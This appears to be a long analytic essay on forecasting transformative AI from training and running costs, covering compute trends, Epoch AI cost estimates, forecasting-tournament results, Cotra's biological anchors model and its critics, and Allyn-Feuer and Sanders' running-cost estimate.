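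The trend had ended before Lohn and Musser wrote. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the computation used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, while OpenAI's line implied about ten doublings. Lohn and Musser saw a sign of this themselves in GPT-3, which used less than a fifth of the computation that the line predicted for its release date. *Projecting compute trends in machine learning* uses a broader set of models and also finds a slower rate, with a doubling time of six months since the start of deep learning. That is a factor of 4 a year, compared with 11.5 on OpenAI's line. Over four and a half years, the difference compounds to a factor of more than a hundred.

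Lohn and Musser were right that the trend had to break, but their inference about where progress would come from has a more mixed record. They noted that between 2012 and 2018, better algorithms cut the computation needed to match AlexNet 25-fold, while the computation used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms accounted for about a fifth of the combined gain. At the more recent rates given earlier, a factor of 3.0 a year for efficiency and 3.6 for computation, they account for nearly half. This suggests that the balance shifted towards algorithms, although the rates for image recognition and language models may not be comparable.

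But developers kept scaling up. CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* still suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing, whereas Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The trend can't continue at 11.5-fold a year, but Lohn and Musser's argument allows it to continue at 4-fold for many years.

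### Measuring the cost directly

The OpenAI line measured computation, which forecasters had to convert into dollars. In January 2023 Ben Cottier of Epoch AI published the cost estimates mentioned earlier, for 124 systems going back to 2009. Cottier divided each system's training FLOP by the FLOP that a dollar of hardware would deliver over two years at 35% of peak speed, and left out the cost of electricity. Combining two versions of this method, Cottier found that costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about threefold, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.56 orders of magnitude. For the 25 largest systems since late 2015, costs grew by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6-fold.

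The forecast depends heavily on which of these rates is used. Cottier estimated when a training run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP, the ceiling Cotra had used. The faster rate gives 2032. Cottier's best guess, which assumes the slower rate and a starting cost of $380 million in 2025, is 2040, with a range of 2033 to 2062.

Outliers probably skewed both OpenAI's and Cottier's estimates, in opposite directions. AlphaGo Zero used far more computation than other models of its time. It came at the end of OpenAI's data, which made the trend look steep, but near the start of Cottier's sample of large systems, which made later growth look slow. Cottier recognised this effect but still thought spending at the frontier was slowing. Cottier's trend put the cost of the largest training run at the start of 2030 at $80 million, but actual costs passed that figure years earlier.

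In 2024 Cottier and colleagues rebuilt the estimates from the prices of actual equipment. They add the price of the chip to that of the rest of the server and the network between servers. They then count the value this equipment loses during the training run as a cost. The loss depends on how fast chips improve for the same price, and is about 28% in the first year. For example, if a chip and its share of the other equipment are worth $30,000 when the run begins, each hour of training costs about $1.10 in lost value. They calculate the cost of electricity by multiplying the chip-hours by the power each chip draws, the data centre's overhead and the price per kilowatt-hour. On average, chips account for 44% of the total cost and electricity for 9%.

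Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs for only four models, because each estimate required counting the people named in the model's paper. They assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of their time on the project and cost about $330,000 a year. GPT-3 had 25 contributors and GPT-4 had 284, while the hardware cost of development, including experiments, rose from $4 million to $90 million. Staff and hardware costs both grew greatly, so the staff share of the total stayed roughly the same.

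For 41 models, each among the ten largest when it came out, the cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimating costs from cloud rents gives a similar growth rate, 2.5-fold a year, but costs about twice as high. The growth rate is therefore better established than the cost of any single model. Leaving out models trained on Google's chips, whose prices are estimates because Google doesn't sell them, raises the rate to about threefold.

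If training costs grow 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, a single run will cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Uncertainty about the growth rate alone means the cost at that date could be anywhere from about $560 million to $2.3 billion. Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, which would be ahead of the trend.

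The table compares the projections. The last row extends the 2.4-fold trend further than Cottier and colleagues did.

| Projection | Starting cost | Yearly growth in cost | Ceiling | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | $10 million in 2018 | 5- to 8-fold | $200 billion | 2023–2024 |
| Lohn and Musser, constant prices | $450 million at the end of 2021 | 11.5-fold | US GDP | June 2026 |
| Epoch AI 2023, all systems | $3.3 million in 2022 | 3.1-fold | $233 billion | 2032 |
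| Epoch AI 2023, best guess | $380 million in 2025 | 1.6-fold | $233 billion | 2040 |
| Cottier and colleagues, extended | $40 million in 2023 | 2.4-fold | $233 billion | 2033 |

Lohn and Musser's ceiling grows by 3% a year, while the other rows hold theirs fixed. If those ceilings grew at the same rate, the date in the last row would be about four months later, and the 2040 date about a year later. Economic growth matters more than in Lohn and Musser's projection because costs grow more slowly here, but the effect is still small.

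Apart from Carey's starting cost, which includes earlier experiments, these figures cover only the final training run. A developer can move money from the final run to experiments, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, so spending on final runs could flatten while total spending keeps rising.

### The extrapolation to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, extends recent trends to 2030. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continues, the largest models of 2030 will take about 10^29 FLOP to train, a thousand times as much as those of 2025. The hardware for such a run would cost about $200 billion to buy, close to 1% of US GDP. Developing one model would cost less, in the billions, because the same hardware would later be used for other work.

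Epoch expects private companies to spend this amount, which is ten times what Carey thought a private company could spend. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, had also concluded that companies as large as today's largest could pay for about a million times GPT-4's effective compute without government help. Carey estimated the limit on private spending from 2017 research budgets, and that limit rose once AI promised larger returns.

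Epoch's main evidence that companies will be willing to pay is that the leading developers' revenue has been growing two- to threefold a year. If that growth continued to 2030, revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Spending plans already in place also fit the spending trend up to 2028. These plans seem to me stronger evidence than the revenue growth, since the revenue record is only a few years long and further growth depends on what AI will be able to do.

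The supply of chips may limit training runs before money does, as in Lohn and Musser's projection. A frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power, by Epoch's estimate, and that stock grows about 2.3-fold a year. If the computing power used by frontier runs grows four- to fivefold a year, a single run would need the entire stock at some point between about 2030 and 2032. The purchase price of the hardware, growing 2.5-fold a year from $200 billion in 2030, would not reach US GDP until about 2035.

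Small differences in the growth rate compound quickly. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, wrote that trillion-dollar training runs were possible by the end of the decade if spending kept tripling every year. Six years of tripling multiplies spending by 729, so reaching $1 trillion by 2030 would require a run costing about $1.4 billion in 2024, whereas Korinek put the actual cost that year in the hundreds of millions. If spending grew 2.4-fold a year instead, it would multiply by only 191 over the same six years.

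### What forecasters expected

People can account for things that a fitted line ignores, so their forecasts might be more accurate. One test of this is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on various catastrophic risks. The tournament included a question about how much the computation for the most expensive AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

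Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million (*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*) and the experts' was $60 million (*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*). Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025, although by 2022 she thought that less likely.

The cost of GPT-4 passed the superforecasters' figure in March 2023, 21 months early. On the 2.4-fold trend, the largest run at the end of 2024 would have cost about $190 million, five times the superforecasters' median and three times the experts'. Cotra's figure was probably too high, but it was off by a smaller factor than the superforecasters'. Hadshar points out that it was unclear in October 2022 how much OpenAI was spending on GPT-4, so the forecasters lacked an important fact.

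Their longer forecasts were further off. The superforecasters expected spending to double only every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, which implies a record of about $300 million in 2050. Epoch's 2025 report already put the cost of frontier models at hundreds of millions of dollars. The superforecasters' range for yearly growth was 6.4 to 11% and the experts' was 5.7 to 19.5%, while Epoch's range, based on past trends, was 34 to 91%.

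At the superforecasters' pace, doubling every 8.4 years, spending that started at $35 million would take 107 years to reach $233 billion, or 166 years if economic growth raised that ceiling by 3% a year. Slower spending growth also pushes back the forecast date of transformative AI. Epoch's Direct Approach model, which estimates the required computation from how performance improves with scale, gives a median date of 2036 with Epoch's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' inputs and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Spending growth accounts for more of the difference than any other input.

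Many of the low forecasts applied a modest multiplier to current costs. Teams argued that the largest runs had cost around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep models small. One team cited Carey's calculation that the 2018 trend could not continue because it would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than any company could pay. That was correct, but it gave no reason to expect spending to stay near $10 million, because $200 billion is 20,000 times as much. Participants who made higher forecasts looked at company budgets and past megaprojects to see how far spending might rise within that range.

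The tournament's other AI questions show the same bias. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined four AI benchmarks, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Across all 38 questions resolved so far, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. That supports starting from trends, but Lohn and Musser's line shows that a trend based on a few extreme models can fail badly.

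### Why the ceiling doesn't date transformative AI

Carey tried to relate the spending trend to AI ability by estimating when a training run would use as much computation as a human brain does during childhood. Simulating a brain at 10^18 FLOP per second for eighteen years takes about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which the 2018 trend would have reached within 3.5 years. But published estimates of the brain's computation ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP per second. By the lowest estimate, AlphaGo Zero had already used as much computation as a childhood requires, even though it could only play Go. If the highest estimate were right, the trend would reach its economic limit long before the milestone.

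It is also unclear whether a childhood is the right length of training. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games before it surpassed the best humans. At an hour a game, that is about 300 years of nonstop play. A general system might need more experience because it has more to learn, or less because it can start from existing human knowledge.

OpenAI presented the rapid growth in computation as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems, but AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* gives the opposite interpretation. If computation had grown faster than people realised, then each unit had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was also less sustainable. The same data could therefore support a later date for transformative AI.

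Epoch acknowledges in its 2025 report that extrapolating scale can't predict when AI will match skilled humans at every cognitive task. Benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, and fixing some weaknesses may require new algorithms, whose arrival can't be predicted from spending trends. A cost curve can show when $200 billion of hardware is likely to be in use, but judging whether that is enough requires a separate estimate of the FLOP needed for transformative AI.

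## The biological anchors estimate: a training run capped at 1% of GDP

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) forecasts when someone will be able and willing to pay to train a "transformative model", a single AI model that would be transformative if people ran many copies of it. Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation, measured in FLOP, the training would take with the methods of 2020, and how much money would be available to pay for it. Her median forecast was 2052. When she shared the draft online, she warned that many of the inputs were still in flux.

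Earlier forecasts of this kind were simpler. In a 2021 interview, Cotra recalled that Ray Kurzweil and others had expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, at perhaps $1,000, which implied a date between 2010 and 2030. She thought this was too early because it left out the computation needed to find the right program to run. In machine learning, training finds that program, and it takes far more computation than running it.

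### From one brain to 10^35 FLOP

Cotra's central estimate, based on research by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, is that a computer would need 10^15 FLOP per second to match a human brain. Synapses fire about once a second, and each firing counts as one to ten FLOP. Neurons may also do complicated computation internally, but the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron would have to do a great deal of it to change the total.

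A transformative model might need more computation than a brain because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. A camera, for example, is bulkier than an eye and has fewer megapixels. Cotra multiplied the estimate for the brain by about 100 to allow for this, then divided by ten because the model wouldn't need every ability a brain has. The result is 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second.

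The training cost follows in three steps:

1. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. If each one contributes 1 to 100 FLOP every time the model runs, and the model runs between once every ten seconds and ten times a second, 10^16 FLOP per second implies about 3 × 10^14 parameters.
2. Larger models need more training examples. Cotra assumed that the number of examples grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, based partly on experiments with language models. This gives about 10^13 examples.
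3. Each example lasts for the "effective horizon", H, which is the number of subjective seconds the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse.

Multiplying these gives 10^16 × 10^13 × H, or 10^29 × H FLOP. Cotra's figure is closer to 10^30 × H, probably because she multiplied whole probability distributions and not just their central values. The horizon H is about one second for predicting the next word, but it could be years for scientific research. She couldn't settle which horizon was right, so she treated short, medium and long horizons as separate hypotheses and added three other hypotheses. Epoch AI gives the median for each.

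| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs in its first 32 years, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | H is 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and a horizon of years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | H is 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
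| Long horizon | H is 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of natural selection | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are too low. Epoch AI's summary gives the short and long horizons slightly different weights, 15% and 20%, but this makes little difference to the result.

Each anchor is a wide distribution, and the weighted sum of all six gives the probability that any given amount of computation would be enough. The three smallest anchors hold 35% of the weight and the medium horizon holds another 30%, so the median lies in the medium-horizon range, at roughly 10^35 FLOP. The combined distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude. Cotra thought this uncertainty was larger than the uncertainty from everything she had left out.

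### Price, algorithms and spending

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this would double every 2.5 years until it reached a limit of 10^24. Her figure for 2025 was therefore 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, close to the 4.5 × 10^17 calculated earlier for a rented H800 chip.

She based her estimate of algorithmic progress on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, but slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow image-recognition benchmark, but not for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Training one might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She limited the total gain to between one and five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. She said in the report that she had spent less time on this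 than on any of the other three main parts of the model.

Cotra started her spending forecast with AlphaStar, the largest training run in a published paper, which cost about $1 million. She guessed that unpublished runs had cost $2 million to $8 million, and she expected spending on a single run to rise rapidly to $1 billion in 2025. The big technology companies each had around $100 billion in cash and could borrow several hundred billion more, so she thought one of them might spend a few hundred billion dollars on a single run by 2040. That implies spending would double about every two years after 2025.

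The spending path stops at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Cotra based this ceiling on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon. From these she inferred that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years. Transformative AI would probably be worth more, both economically and strategically, so she raised this to 1% a year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total. She assumed that the whole project would cost five times as much as the final training run:

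ceiling for the final run = 1% of GDP × 5 years ÷ 5 = 1% of one year's GDP

Without the upward adjustment, the ceiling would be 0.75% × 4 ÷ 5, or 0.6%. The precedents are also a little weaker as evidence than they seem. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4% of GDP, less than half of Carey's figure, and NASA's peak spending during Apollo at about 0.8%. Cotra's 0.75% for four years would therefore mean spending close to NASA's peak every year for four years. The division by five is also uncertain. Denain and Wu's company accounts suggest a multiple between four and ten, which would move the 1% ceiling to somewhere between 0.5% and 1.25% of GDP.

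Cotra considered using world output instead, but she would then have wanted a smaller percentage, because countries coordinate less well with each other than a single country does internally and because there were fewer precedents to go by.

### When spending reaches the ceiling

The budget for one run in year t, counted from 2025, is the smaller of two amounts:

spending path = $1 billion × 2^(t/2)

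ceiling = $262 billion × 1.03^t

One percent of US GDP was $233 billion in 2021, and four years of 3% annual growth raises that ceiling to $262 billion in 2025. Spending reaches the ceiling ln(262) ÷ (ln(2)/2 − ln(1.03)) = 17.6 years later, in 2042, when one run costs about $440 billion. If GDP had stayed at its 2021 level, spending would reach the ceiling in 2040.

Until 2042 the budget grows by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, doubling every two years. After that it grows by 0.013 orders of magnitude a year, and the next doubling takes 23 years. The table shows how much computation the budget buys if the price of computation falls steadily until it reaches Cotra's limit.

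| Year | Budget for one run | FLOP per dollar | FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 |
| 2043 | $446 billion | 6 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 2052 | $583 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^32 |
| 2075 | $1.1 trillion | 4 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^35 |
| 2100 | $2.4 trillion | 10^24 | 2 × 10^36 |

For each year, Cotra estimated the probability that the largest affordable training run would provide enough FLOP to train a transformative model, allowing for better algorithms. According to Epoch AI, the probabilities were about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She rounded her own median to 2050 and thought medians from 2040 to 2080 were plausible.

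The early part of Cotra's path already looks too low. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the largest models of 2030 will take about 10^29 FLOP to train, an amount the path doesn't reach until 2034.

### Changing one input at a time

A simplified version of the model shows which inputs matter. Suppose a transformative model needs exactly 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods, the midpoint of Cotra's distribution, and that better algorithms halve this every four years. The training run then becomes affordable in 2052, the same year as her median. Her stated halving times are shorter, but her model slows progress as it approaches a cap, and the four-year figure averages in that slowdown. The table changes one assumption at a time, and the rows that change algorithmic progress don't cap it.

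| Change | Affordability date |
|---|---|
| None | 2052 |
| Ceiling of 0.1% of GDP | 2057 |
| Ceiling of 10% of GDP | 2048 |
| GDP does not grow | 2054 |
| GDP grows 5% a year | 2051 |
| GDP grows 30% a year | 2048 |
| Price of computation halves every 1.5 years | 2044 |
| Price of computation halves every 4 years | 2059 |
| Price of computation stays at its 2025 level | 2089 |
| No algorithmic progress | 2070 |
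| Required FLOP halves every 16 months | 2040 |
| Required FLOP falls threefold every year | 2033 |

Raising or lowering the cap tenfold moves the date when the training run becomes affordable by only four or five years. Raising it to 10% of GDP moves the date less than lowering it to 0.1%, because the run becomes affordable, at about $3 trillion, before spending reaches the higher cap. If GDP grew by 30% a year, the economy could afford far more, but spending would still double only every two years, so the date would come just four years earlier.

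Ordinary economic growth of 3% a year brings the date forward by two years compared with no growth. The effect is small because growth only starts to raise the budget in 2042, when spending reaches the cap of 1% of GDP, and from then on cheaper chips and better algorithms account for most of the progress toward an affordable training run. Reaching the cap sooner would not change the 2052 date, since spending will already have been at the cap for a decade.

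The amount of computation required has a larger effect on the date. Replacing 10^35 FLOP with the short-horizon median of 10^32 gives a date of 2040, while using the long-horizon median of 10^37 gives 2061. Faster algorithmic progress has a similar effect and can bring the date forward by nearly two decades.

### Objections to the model

Setting the budget as a share of GDP doesn't explain why anyone would spend the money. A company would presumably compare the cost with the profit it expects. In the discussion of her draft, Cotra agreed that starting from this comparison could lead to a better forecast. A forecaster would estimate how much a transformative model would add to the world economy and how much of that its developer could keep, then work out how much a rational company would invest. Another participant thought actual spending could be higher than this amount, since some of the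 money might come from people who don't expect a return. Cotra thought it more likely to be lower, because companies can't always raise enough capital.

Lennart Heim, who works on computing policy, made the related point to Fortune (2024) that nobody would put 1% of GDP into one training run unless they expected a very capable model. If so, the spending path depends on how well earlier models perform, which a fixed doubling time can't capture. This is a good objection to the path as a description of how companies behave, but it affects the median date less, because even a ceiling ten times too high or too low would move that date by only a few years.

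Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous, objected to the anchors themselves because he thought brains and AI programs use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is almost no help in estimating the amount an AI needs. The blogger Scott Alexander reviews the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, and suggested a test using past progress. If algorithms had become about fifty times more efficient since deep learning began, older techniques with fifty times more computation should have matched any AI result of 2021. He thought they plainly couldn't. On Alexander's interpretation, the model allows for gradual improvements to existing methods but not for a change of method.

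Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra hadn't made. She didn't claim that transformative AI would actually come from training one brain-sized model. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. Training one enormous model is a crude way to build transformative AI, so the year when it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit, since someone might find a cheaper way first. But that defence doesn't support the common reading of 2052 as the most likely date.

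Other critics thought data would run out before money did. Cotra's median model needs about 22 trillion training examples, and a commenter on her later update cited an estimate that only about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public text were available. An early reviewer of the draft said the framework could account for this concern by raising the required FLOP and slowing the rate at which it falls. That works mathematically, but the required FLOP then represents the difficulty of collecting data and no longer has much to do with brains.

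Another objection, from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, is that the model is essentially an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law continues. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, almost any amount of it eventually becomes affordable. Alexander answered in his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten that every forecast has background assumptions of this kind, and that Cotra's is still useful because it turns them into a date.

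The simplified model partly supports nostalgebraist's criticism. If the price of computation stayed at its 2025 level, the date would move from 2052 to 2089, the largest change in the table, and it would be later still with Cotra's caps on algorithmic progress. But removing algorithmic progress delays the date by 18 years, and keeping the budget at $1 billion delays it by 14, so hardware is the largest of three important factors. Nostalgebraist's more important criticism turned out to be one made in passing, that the algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

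Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident. Cotra used a probability distribution for the required computation but single values for how quickly hardware and algorithms would improve, so her final probabilities leave out uncertainty about these rates, though plausible changes to either move the date by many years. Alexander notes that Cotra had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. He suggests that if she had given the rate of algorithmic progress a wide distribution, a formal sensitivity analysis would have shown how much the result depended on it. Readers could already change the inputs themselves, and those chosen by Hadshar's superforecasters give a much later median of about 2090.

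### Cotra's revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35% and gave a 60% probability by 2050.

The most important change was to her definition of transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon produce others that could automate the rest of science. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. She also thought a model could learn programming with a short horizon, and gave substantial weight to the idea that a language model of about brain size might be enough.

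Cotra had also found that her 2020 price of computation was too high by a factor of nearly ten. In the simplified model, correcting this brings the date forward by about five years. But the corrected figure implies almost 4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar in 2025, about eight times what a rented H800 delivers at $2 an hour. Developers that own their chips may pay half as much, but that still leaves about a fourfold gap, so her original figure seems to have been the better forecast.

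Experiments with a model called Chinchilla, however, showed that large models should train on more data than Cotra had assumed, which raises the cost of training a model of a fixed size. One reader found this conclusion strange, because the same discovery meant that developers could get better results for the same money. Both effects are real. The higher cost matters if transformative AI requires a brain-sized model, and the better results matter if it requires only a certain level of performance.

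Readers also noticed that the new probabilities rose by almost four percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 but by only one point a year over the following decade. Cotra defended the general shape by arguing that spending could rise quickly because it was starting from a low level, so if transformative AI was going to arrive through scaling, it would probably arrive during that rise. If it hadn't, spending would be too high by the 2040s or 2050s to keep growing at the same pace. One commenter agreed that spending growth would slow at some point, but replied that her numbers made sense only if she was fairly sure it would slow right around 2040.

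She later shortened her forecast again, to a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032, although for a weaker milestone than transformative AI. Her 2020 model gave about 5% and 10% for those dates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, March 2026), she wrote that her forecasts from January already looked too conservative. She had expected the best AI systems at the end of 2026 to succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026. These later forecasts rely much more on what AI systems can do than on what a training run costs.

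### Spending and algorithms since 2020

Cotra's spending forecast has held up fairly well, though partly because two errors offset each other. If costs follow the trend in Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, growing 2.4-fold a year, the largest training run reaches $1 billion about two years later than she expected. But she also expected growth to slow to 1.4-fold a year after 2025. If costs stay on Epoch's trend instead, they will overtake her forecast in about 2028 and reach 1% of GDP nine years earlier than she predicted.

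The algorithmic forecast was much further off. Alexander's retrospective draws on John Crox's comparison of the model's inputs with Epoch AI's later data. Crox was assessing Tom Davidson's extension of the model for Open Philanthropy, but most of the comparison also applies to Cotra's original. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was 3.0. Over five years, her rate gives about a fourfold gain, while the measured rate gives a gain of more than 240-fold. The forecast also left out the trend toward longer training runs, which added to the growth in computation.

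Alexander attributes the error to the choice of AlexNet. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies by about a factor of ten with the difficulty of the task, and matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task. This explains part of the error, but Cotra's own adjustments seem to have mattered more. In the simplified model, keeping the AlexNet rate of one halving every 16 months, without slowing or capping it, moves the date from 2052 to 2040, about 12 years earlier. Replacing it with the measured rate moves the date only another seven years, to 2033.

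The cap might still be right. Cotra's largest cap allows five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, which algorithms improving threefold each year from 2020 would reach in about ten and a half years. If progress then stopped, the date would be around 2038 instead of 2033.

Crox got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model. The simplified version of Cotra's model gives 2031 if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from 2025. Alexander concludes that the model's structure was sound and that one bad parameter ruined the forecast. He also argues that the strange anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancel out. Indeed, keeping only the medium horizon moves the date by just three years, to 2049. But that small change depends on the weights Cotra chose, and using only the short or only the long horizon gives a date about a decade away from hers.

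Critics attacked this defence in their replies to the retrospective. Multiplying several rough guesses works when each is off by a small factor, because the errors partly cancel. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two typically give a total error of less than a factor of five. But if one guess has no connection to the real quantity, multiplying or averaging won't fix it. The critics thought the anchor based on the computation done by ancient worms was a guess of that kind, and that including it cast doubt on the judgement behind the other anchors.

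People also disagreed about whether the change of method Yudkowsky predicted had occurred. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models compute for longer before they answer. GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. One critic thought this was the kind of shift that makes forecasts based on training computation unreliable. Alexander considers it too small to explain the error, and others pointed out that longer answers soon become expensive. Even so, training cost alone now explains less of a model's ability.

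Some critics suspected that a model with so many adjustable inputs would tend to produce a date its audience found respectable. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader noted that Cotra's 2022 update gave about five reasons for a shorter forecast, none of them simply that algorithms were improving faster than she had assumed. The reader admitted that this didn't prove social pressure. Cotra had raised the possibility herself in that update, writing that a large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable, which gave her a motive to change her mind too slowly.

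## The cost of running AI compared with human wages

Cotra's model covers the cost of training a transformative model but not the cost of running it. An employer won't replace someone who earns $30 an hour with an AI that costs $3,000 an hour, so an AI that expensive could match people at every job without changing most of the economy.

Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI essay contest asked how likely it was that, by 2043, AI could do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges' own probabilities ranged from about 10% to 45%. One entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), made a very pessimistic estimate of the cost of running AI and put the probability at 0.4%.

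### A bar of $25 an hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defined "roughly human cost" as $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work. That must cover running the model, a robot body if the job needs one, and a share of the training cost. They deliberately chose a high figure, above what 90% of the world's workers earn, partly because twenty years of economic growth would make such wages more common. Wages that kept pace with 3% growth would rise by about 80% in that time, which is a quarter of an order of magnitude, compared with the gap of at least five orders of magnitude that they found.

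The contest's definition is also stricter than Karnofsky's, which is met if an AI does the work that earns half of all wages. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would not count an AI that advised governments and wrote best-selling books if running it took outsized amounts of computation.

They estimated the running cost from the human brain, starting with Cotra's figure of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second and correcting it in two ways. First, one study needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the behaviour of a single real one, which multiplies the figure by 1,000. Second, Cotra counted computation only when a synapse fires, about once a second, but a neuron processes its inputs whether or not it fires, and it can fire about 100 times a second. This multiplies the figure by another 100, giving 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second.

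Nvidia's H100 chip delivered about 10^15 useful FLOP per second, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that a very large customer could rent one for $2.50 an hour.

running cost per hour = FLOP per second needed ÷ FLOP per second per chip × hourly rent per chip

This gives a cost of $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. At the upper end, electricity alone would cost about $100,000 an hour, and 100 million such AIs would use roughly as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Chips can't plausibly improve enough to fix this by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were therefore over 99% sure that if AI did meet the bar by then, it would be because it needed far less computation than a brain.

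They estimated the probability that AI would cost less than $25 an hour by combining two distributions, one for chips and one for the computation needed. For chips, they extended the recent 27% annual improvement in price-performance for fifteen years, which left five years to build the factories. That gives a 38-fold gain, and they put the chance of at least a hundredfold gain at 48%. For the computation needed, they gave ten possibilities a 10% chance each, from less than 1/100,000 of a brain to more than 100,000 brains. The combinations that cost less than $25 an hour add up to 16%.

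This figure is sensitive to how they divided up the possibilities. Several combinations cost exactly $25, such as an AI that needs 10^17 FLOP per second on chips ten times better than those of 2023. Counting these as successes would raise the 16% to about 25%.

### Multiplying ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought transformative AI required ten steps, one of which was making AI cheap enough to run. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

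| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running cost falls below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
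| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The running cost lowers the estimated probability more than any other step, by a factor of six. If the cost were certain to fall far enough, the estimate would still be only 2.5%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The typical step has a probability of 58%, and ten of those multiply to 0.4%. The obvious objection is that the steps aren't independent. If AI needed little computation, it would be cheap to run, and the world would also need fewer chips and power stations. Similarly, an AI that could do most jobs could help design robots.

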